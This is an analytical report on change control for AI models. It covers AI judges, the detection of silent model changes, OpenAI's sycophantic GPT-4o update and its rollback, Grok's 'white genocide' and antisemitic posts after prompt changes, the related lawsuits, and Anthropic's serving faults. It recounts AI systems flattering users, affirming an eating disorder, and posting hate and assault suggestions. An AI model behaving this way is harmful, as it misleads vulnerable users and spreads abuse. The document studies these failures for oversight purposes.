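There is some evidence that model judges can do this kind of work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The judges also tended to favour longer answers and were influenced by the order of the answers. The study tested much older models on general conversations, so its figures are weak evidence about clinical grading today.

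The more serious criticism applies when a maker uses the judge to choose which update to release. A judge that is accurate overall can still compare two versions wrongly if the new version makes mistakes that the judge tends to miss. The following figures are invented.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong answers that the judge catches | 80% | 40% |
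| Good answers that the judge wrongly fails | 3% | 3% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Judge's agreement with clinicians | 96.7% | 95.3% |

The new version makes 50% more mistakes than the old one, yet the judge gives it a better score, and the judge's agreement with clinicians stays above 95%. Clinicians could detect the problem by reading answers that the judge had passed. If they read 500 such answers from each version, they would find about two wrong answers from the old version and nine from the new one.

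Choosing among many candidates makes this worse, because the highest score is likely to go to a version whose mistakes the judge misses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained small models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement, then optimised a language model's answers for the small models' scores. Those scores kept rising with more optimisation, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. The problem is the same as with the overused test set, except that new patients would not solve it, because the judge would make the same mistakes on them.

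The judge may also be another company's model, which that company can change. If the symptom assistant's score drops overnight, either the assistant has become worse or the judge has become stricter. The maker can check which by keeping a few hundred old answers with clinicians' grades and having the judge regrade them each time it scores the assistant. If the judge's grades for those answers change, the judge has changed. Using the same supplier for the device and the judge is a poor choice because one update could change both at once and give them the same blind spots.

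An AI judge is well suited to finding conversations that a clinician should read, but its ratings are a weak basis for approving a model update unless clinicians also grade a random sample of answers from the old and new versions, including answers the judge rated highly.

### How a customer can notice an unannounced change

If a supplier changes its model without notice, the device maker has to detect the change from outside. The simplest method is to send the same test prompts on a schedule and score the answers. In a submission to the FDA in October 2024, Innolitics proposed doing this every night and asked whether it would be enough to catch unexpected changes to a cloud supplier's model.

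A device maker's chance of detecting a change in the underlying model depends on the size of the change and the number of answers it tests. Suppose a symptom assistant normally fails 2% of its test answers and a new model would fail 4%. By the usual statistical standards, the maker needs about 1,100 answers from before the change and 1,100 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. But those standards allow false alarms 5% of the time, or about 18 a year if the test runs every night, and staff will soon learn to ignore them. Cutting false alarms to about one every three years, with the same chance of detecting a real change, takes about 2,500 answers a night.

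A 2023 dispute shows how hard the scores can be to interpret. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

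Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that habitually answered "yes" would score near 100% and one that habitually answered "no" would score near zero, even if neither could recognise a prime. In the code test, the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the study counted as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct.

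Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime to the test. GPT-4 then scored 84% in March and 51% in June, so some of the decline on that task remained. It may not matter much to a customer whether a model has become less capable or has only changed how it presents its answers. A program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working in June even if the code had improved. Similarly, if a new model put its warnings under a heading that the symptom assistant's software did not display, patients would miss them, however good the model's medical knowledge was.

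Scoring can also miss a change that leaves the test answers right. A customer can instead compare the answers themselves, by collecting a sample from before and a sample from now and testing whether both could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) call this *Model Equality Testing*. It requires a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The test statistic, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

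average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 among the old answers, 0.58 among the new ones, and 0.50 between the two groups, the result is 0.18. To see whether chance could explain that, the customer shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the result is at least 0.18.

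With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect a range of alterations, including compressing a model's weights to save money and training it further. Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At 11 of them, the answers did not match those from the weights Meta had published. A customer of a closed model has no public weights to compare against, so it has to save its own reference answers, ideally on the day it finishes testing the device.

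Some suppliers also return the probabilities that the model assigned to possible next words, which reveal much more than the words themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single output token many times and compare the average log probabilities over time. They use averages because the values vary slightly even when the model has not changed. Their method could detect as little as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

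The test can detect very small changes, most of which will make no difference to any patient. A maker could run this inexpensive test often and run the full medical benchmark only when it detects a change. This works only if the supplier reveals probabilities. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that methods relying on text alone can miss when a supplier subtly compresses a model or sends only some requests to a different one.

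### What an alarm leaves unexplained

When an alarm goes off, the maker knows that the model's answers changed between two dates, but not why. The supplier may have replaced the weights, added a filter, changed the router or had a fault in its serving software. The maker's own staff may also have caused the change by editing a prompt.

Suppose the failure rate on the test prompts rises from 2% to 3.8%. This could happen because every request now goes to a slightly worse model, or because one request in ten goes to a model that fails 20% of the time while the rest still go to the old one. In the second case, a few patients face a much greater danger, and turning off one route would remove it.

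A device maker can narrow down the cause of a change without the supplier's help. It can send the test prompts straight to the supplier's model, leaving out its own instructions and documents. If those answers have changed too, the maker's edits can't be the whole explanation. The maker can also test an alias and a snapshot side by side. If only the alias has changed, the supplier has probably pointed it at another model. If both changed on the same night, the cause is more likely a component they share, though the maker would need the supplier's records to confirm which component.

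None of this establishes what harmed a particular patient. That requires a replay test. After an unannounced change to the model, the device maker may have only the old model's saved answers to test prompts, which probably don't include the patient's question.

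## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Much of the other information comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff called the April version HH and the version it replaced GG.

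### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Weights that users got |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG | GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing HH | GG or HH |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release | HH |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain; OpenAI monitors the update and edits the system prompt late on Sunday | HH |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours | HH or GG |
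| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account | GG, once the rollback was complete |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account | GG |

OpenAI expected users to notice little difference and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted on the Friday that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

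OpenAI edited the prompt as a stopgap while it prepared the rollback. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the old and new prompts, which someone had extracted from ChatGPT. The edit replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

An OpenAI employee wrote at the time that the original system message had caused the problem. As Willison notes, OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The mistake was easy to make because a new instruction can suppress a fault that came from the weights. The phrase could still have contributed despite its age, since new weights can respond more strongly to an old instruction, as in the hotel example. OpenAI has published no test of that possibility.

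### How separate improvements could add up to flattery

GPT-4o in ChatGPT was an adaptive model. Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. For each update, engineers typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model.

Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also made other changes, including some meant to improve the use of memory and bring in fresher data.

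OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how tests of the individual changes could miss this. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the candid reply as long as approval has less than a third of the total weight. If three changes each move 15% of the total weight from the primary signal to approval, the candid reply still scores higher after any one or two of them. After all three, approval has 45% of the weight, and the flattering reply scores 0.68 while the candid reply scores about 0.58. The real changes were more varied, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

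### How firmly the evidence identifies a cause

There is strong evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic. People complained immediately after the release, OpenAI's staff agreed within days, and the company withdrew the model even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation. The evidence that any individual change in the update had this effect is much weaker.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams identified "the culprit" as the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked. These explanations are compatible, but they leave open whether the ratings signal alone would have caused the problem. The evidence against memory is the weakest, because OpenAI had seen it make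 sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI could separate the causes as the hotel did, by replaying the same prompts with different combinations of the changes, but it would have to train a separate model for each combination. The engineers had already built many candidates with slightly different recipes, so they may have had some of the comparisons they needed. Neither account reports results from any such comparison.

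In a post on 27 April, quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included GG, the version OpenAI went back to. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, also argues that the April update greatly worsened an existing pattern. If so, the differences between GG and HH can explain only the increase in sycophancy, and the sycophancy that was already there must have come from earlier training or design decisions.

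### Why the tests passed

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions before release, generally looked good. The evaluations covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, and its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The lack of a sycophancy test in OpenAI's release decisions therefore had more to do with the company's priorities than with any technical obstacle.

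OpenAI next ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Users preferred HH, and four employees told the New York Times that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

This was poor evidence that HH was safe, because the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. HH was also the favourite among a few finalists chosen from many candidates, and that selection makes a high score less reliable, as it does with an AI judge.

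The test also could not reveal rare but serious harm, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. After August 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 people on each version would include about 70 such users in each group. A 20% increase would add about 14 users, too few to distinguish from chance even if OpenAI had counted them.

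That left the staff who try out each model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI states that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to The New York Times, however, a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off, and three employees said it had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. The difference bears on what OpenAI knew when it released the update.

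Managers went with the positive numbers despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. In the managers' defence, a company that blocked every model that felt slightly odd to someone would release very little, and OpenAI has not published how often such doubts had proved right before. But OpenAI could have investigated the doubts without cancelling the release. The testers could have written a few hundred prompts from people seeking approval for bad ideas and compared GG's answers with HH's, a modest delay for a product with 500 million weekly users.

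### The new release rules

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if the A/B test results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

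The first of these promises matters most, because it addresses the decision that allowed HH to be released. It is still much weaker than a medical device maker's change control plan, because OpenAI set no pass mark for sycophancy, no outside body has to approve the tests, and the company can change the rules at any time.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A release process that relies on managers to reject an update despite good usage figures will be hardest to follow when the company most wants usage to grow.

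### What the rollback could and could not restore

OpenAI could roll back the update because it still had the previous version and because ChatGPT runs on servers that the company controls, so users did not have to install anything. If OpenAI had instead published the updated model's weights for download, it could have recommended the previous version but could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

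Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to GG, an earlier version that was itself sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore had to weigh those gains against sycophancy when deciding how far to roll back. It describes GG's responses only as "more balanced" and gives no measurements. It also doesn't state which system prompt GG ran with after the rollback, so an investigator could not assume that the whole March configuration had been restored.

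The rollback also did not change conversations that had already taken place. In one test reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. A real user who received such an answer would still have had it after the rollback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting people who had received harmful replies.

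Some effects may have persisted inside the product too. When a user continues an old conversation, the model reads the earlier messages, including any flattery HH wrote. ChatGPT could also have saved memory notes during those days that GG would later use. OpenAI doesn't discuss either possibility in its accounts. More thorough containment would have included marking the conversations and notes from the affected period, so that the company could warn users or exclude the material.

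### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default. GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University that found GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

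Many users were upset. They found GPT-5 colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

The protest shows a difficulty that did not arise in April, when the loudest users wanted the update withdrawn. By the time of the protest, people had used GPT-4o for more than a year, and those most attached to it were likely to object most to losing it. An abrupt withdrawal can itself distress them, which is a reason to give notice and offer support. But it is a weak reason to keep a model available if the problem is its tendency to encourage dependence.

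### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in the first of a series of cases alleging that GPT-4o caused or contributed to deaths and mental illness. The HH update cannot have contributed to his death, because it was released two weeks later.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* instead blames the design of GPT-4o and two earlier changes to OpenAI's rules. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one to stay in the conversation, and that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the complaint, Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

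That increase alone does not show that the February change was responsible. His distress may have been growing for other reasons, and OpenAI also released GG in late March. Both dates in the complaint are the dates of editions of the Model Spec, which guides how OpenAI trains its models. The model in use does not necessarily change on the day a new edition comes out. The plaintiffs would need OpenAI's internal records to show when each rule affected ChatGPT's replies.

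OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

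On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 suits, including the Raines', into one California proceeding, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed (Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026)). The cases were still at an early stage that summer. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether GPT-4o caused any of the alleged harm.

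Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that deliberate design decisions in GPT-4o led to Alice Carrier's suicide. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe suits that eight states filed on 14 October, after Florida filed one in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement on the coordinated cases, arguing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

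### Whether the version matters in court

The plaintiffs in the first cases asked for coordination, arguing that all eight cases involved "the same version" of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, and harm in or after April 2025. That was a reasonable argument for having one judge manage the cases, which only need to share important questions. But "the same version" is wrong, or at least too loose, as a description of the software. GG and HH were both GPT-4o, and OpenAI switched users from one to the other and back within a week.

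How much this matters depends on what a plaintiff is trying to prove. Many of the claims concern features that the plaintiffs attribute to GPT-4o in general, such as persistent memory, a human-like manner and constant encouragement to keep talking. In the suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, for example, the alleged turning point is ChatGPT's upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). If a feature was present in every GPT-4o release, the plaintiff may not need to distinguish between releases. The states may have even less need to, since their main complaint is about what OpenAI told the public.

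Dates matter more for establishing what OpenAI knew. On 2 May 2025 the company wrote that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. People harmed after that date can cite the statement as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk. The Raines have to rely on earlier evidence. They might cite the puzzling emails that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the New York Times that these emails had put the new behaviour "on our radar".

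The exact version matters most when someone claims that a particular update caused a particular injury. Investigators would need to replay the conversation up to the dangerous reply, and they would need OpenAI's records of which weights produced each message.

A conversation that lasts for months shapes what the person writes next. Even with complete records, a replay can show that GG would have answered one message more safely than HH, but it can't show what the person would have written or done after that safer answer. Records of the hotel's cancelled booking don't have this limit.

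## The Grok prompt changes of May and July 2025

OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o before the model began to flatter its users. But when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong twice in 2025 after changes to its instructions, xAI reported no retraining in either case. Both incidents happened on the social network X, where anyone can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

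Someone edited the @grok bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then, with no transition, added a paragraph about attacks on white farmers (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a similar reply (Newsday, 2025).

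The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI reversed the edit but did not explain it until late Thursday, nearly two days after it was made.

### July: antisemitic posts

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that another new instruction was to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

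A second change was live by then. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated a code path it described as "upstream" of the bot, presumably part of the software that prepares text for the model. The update accidentally added a block of old instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's technical account, includes the whole block.

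Jewish Insider reports that on 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

xAI noticed the posts that morning and switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It deleted the old instructions, reran simulations of the threads that had set off the posts, and later turned the bot back on. Its apology came late on Friday 11 July (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length).

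### How a few lines reach every conversation

When someone tags Grok, software combines the system prompt, the thread and the user's question into one text, and the model chooses each word of its reply based on all of it. Companies train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write. If the system prompt contains an instruction about South Africa, the model therefore receives it even when the user asks about baseball, and may follow it unless the wording limits it to relevant questions. Golbeck suspected this kind of mistake, where someone had meant the response to appear less often.

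xAI blamed three of the July instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". None of the July instructions mentioned Jews or Hitler, but in a thread full of abuse, a reply that matches the tone will be abusive too. That reply then becomes part of the thread that Grok reads the next time someone tags it.

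*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that text edits can change prompts instantly. Restoring the old text is just as quick. The weights stay the same, and the next reply uses the restored prompt. By contrast, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore GPT-4o's earlier weights.

Fast prompt edits help only after someone has noticed the problem and knows which text to remove. Even if xAI did not see the July posts until just before noon, Grok kept replying for another three hours. Switching off the replies was cruder, but xAI could do it without knowing which line had caused the problem.

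Restoring a prompt also doesn't remove what the bot has already published. Grok 4, which Musk announced the day after the incident, searched the internet when users asked for its surname, and its searches picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. In response, xAI edited the prompt again, according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes.

### Whether the prompt alone was the cause

The evidence for a prompt change in May is strong. The replies began and ended abruptly, and Golbeck noted that they kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot answers normally vary. CNBC got the same responses from several accounts, so the cause was not one user's history or a faked screenshot.

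The edit seems to have controlled Grok's choice of subject better than its opinions. Many of Grok's replies pointed out that courts had rejected the genocide claim. When Nolan and Smith asked Grok for an explanation, it replied that its creators had told it to accept the claim as real. If Grok did receive that instruction, it followed only part of it.

But a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence. The model can repeat text from its prompt, but it has no record of who wrote that text or why, and it may pick up other people's guesses from X. CNBC found that by Thursday morning Grok's replies denied that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject. In July, one of its posts credited "Elon's recent tweaks" and another blamed "an earlier model iteration".

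The edit may not explain everything Grok got wrong that month. The congressional letter treats a May post doubting that the Nazis murdered six million Jews as part of the same incident, but an instruction about South Africa would not obviously produce that post. Grok's regular prompt, which xAI published on 15 May, contained the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and that line seems at least as likely a cause.

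xAI's best evidence about the cause of the July incident is its own ablation tests, in which it removed parts of the system to see whether the fault disappeared. These pointed to the three lines. xAI also stated that no other service using its models was affected. That is consistent with a fault in the bot's instructions, but it could also be because those services weren't reading hostile threads on X.

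The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a New York Times experiment that supports the general point that prompts can change Grok's views. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through xAI's developer interface, using the prompts xAI had published at different times. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. If the model behind the interface stayed the same, only the prompts can explain the difference. But Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion, so the prompts did not override everything the model had learned. The experiment also didn't test the block of old instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts.

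There are three main reasons to doubt that the old instructions were the whole cause:

- **The other prompt change.** The "politically incorrect" line was live at the same time, and xAI's technical account doesn't mention it. It had been in use for about two days before the outburst, so it was probably not enough by itself. xAI also added a similar line on 12 July, which suggests that it didn't consider the wording dangerous. But the line could still have made the old instructions worse, as the two changes did in the hotel example.
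- **A possible new model.** Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thought the posts probably came from a "soft launch" of a new Grok model (Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly". xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, later told lawmakers that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.
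- **What the model had already learned.** Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he was not surprised by the posts, since companies first train these models on unfiltered online data. Musk partly agreed. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt without fixing Grok, and blamed "too much garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative (2025)).

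Lim's denial and Hall's argument are compatible. Even if the weights did not change that week, they could have been part of the cause, because the same instructions might have made another model merely blunt. xAI is probably right that the old instructions triggered the outburst. Its claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" goes further than its evidence, because xAI reported no test of those instructions on a different model.

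### Why outsiders can't check xAI's account

xAI never released the text of the May edit. Anyone with that text and the model could have asked the HBO question a few hundred times with and without it, which would have been an unusually easy replay test.

In July xAI quoted the instructions it blamed, and by then it was publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending politically correct people does not appear in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

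The record supports xAI's claim that the instructions were old. The July block includes the line about not deferring to mainstream authority that was in the prompt published in May. That makes it more likely that the rest of the block also came from earlier prompts, but it doesn't show when the missing line was in use.

Automatic publication might not have been enough in July, because the update added the instructions while the software was assembling the prompt. The public file could have been up to date and still differed from what the model received. A more useful record would contain the assembled instructions, with users' posts removed, and the time each version went live.

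xAI has also not published how often Grok failed with and without each line. The deletion of the posts, though a sensible way to limit the harm, took away many of the inputs an outsider would need to repeat the test.

### Who was responsible, and what xAI had promised

xAI called the May edit "unauthorized", meaning that it broke the company's internal rules. It admitted that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes, so at least one person could change Grok's instructions for every user without anyone else's approval. xAI had decided who had that access, and it remained responsible for the bot regardless of who made the edit.

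xAI had also had a warning in February 2025, when an employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users spotted the instruction because they could read the prompt, and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025). He described the employee only as a former OpenAI employee.

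xAI did not name anyone in May either. CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but it isn't in the statement that VentureBeat reproduces. Grok used it in a joking reply to a user. For July, xAI blamed an "unintended update" and did not identify who had made or approved it. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" in July, but that was its explanation for May.

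After the May incident xAI made three promises, and eight weeks later the July incident tested them.

| Promise in May | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Publish Grok's prompts so that the public can review every change | xAI published the weekend's changes, but the public history lacked a line that it later blamed |
| Prevent employees from changing the prompt without review | xAI described its usual tests but not whether the 7 July update had gone through them |
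| Have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock | xAI noticed the posts the morning after the update and stopped them that afternoon |

xAI was therefore publishing Grok's prompts, but incompletely. The review rule may have been in place and still have failed, because the old instructions came with a code update, and a reviewer looking only at edits to the prompt would have had nothing to review. A useful review would have to compare the full text the model receives before and after every software update, and test the bot on hostile threads. If the monitoring team existed, it was too slow for a bot that could post the same slur 100 times in an hour.

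### How governments responded

Turkey restricted access to Grok in July over insults to its president. In the United States, the response to the antisemitic posts was mainly letters from members of Congress. On 10 July, a group led by two Democrats and a Republican asked Musk what had changed in Grok and why. On 21 July, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives asked xAI which of the checks it promised in May it had introduced, and whether tests before release had shown any sign of antisemitism.

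Lim answered the first group in August, calling the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and saying xAI had added new tests before release. As Jewish Insider reports it, her letter did not establish which of the May checks were working in July. Tom Suozzi, one of the Democrats who led the group, thanked xAI for a thorough response.

Other House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon, which had announced a $200 million contract with xAI within days of the posts. They asked whether Musk could change the government's version of Grok on his own, and whether the Pentagon had audited it. These questions matter for any customer using a model that its supplier runs, because the supplier can change the prompt in seconds, whether the change fixes a problem or causes one.

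### Whether xAI still publishes its prompts

In November 2025 xAI was more open about its system prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products, and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for its own apps but left out some tool descriptions.

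xAI appears to have stopped soon afterwards. xAI's GitHub page, which now carries the name SpaceXAI, still offers the collection of Grok prompts, but the last update was on 18 November 2025. The company updated other projects on the same page as recently as 10 September 2026. It has released newer models in the meantime, so it is unlikely that the prompts simply stayed the same.

*System Prompts Leaks*, a collection maintained by outsiders, includes a prompt for one of those models, Grok 4.2. Someone investigating a Grok incident in 2026 might have to start from a copy like this, which could be incomplete and wouldn't show when xAI changed each line.

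## The serving faults that degraded Claude

A model's answers can get worse even if nobody changes its weights or prompt. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software caused some Claude users to receive garbled text, broken code or unusually poor answers. Requesting a dated snapshot of a model did not protect customers from these faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in more technical detail than the company usually publishes.

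Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use the models through Anthropic's own services or through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own version of some of the serving software, so a fault can affect Claude on one kind of chip while the same weights work normally on another.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

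A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for a window of a million tokens. From 5 August its routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to those servers. These were ordinary short requests. The long-context servers answered them less well, and Anthropic does not explain why.

On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none is overloaded. As an unintended result, many more short requests went to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

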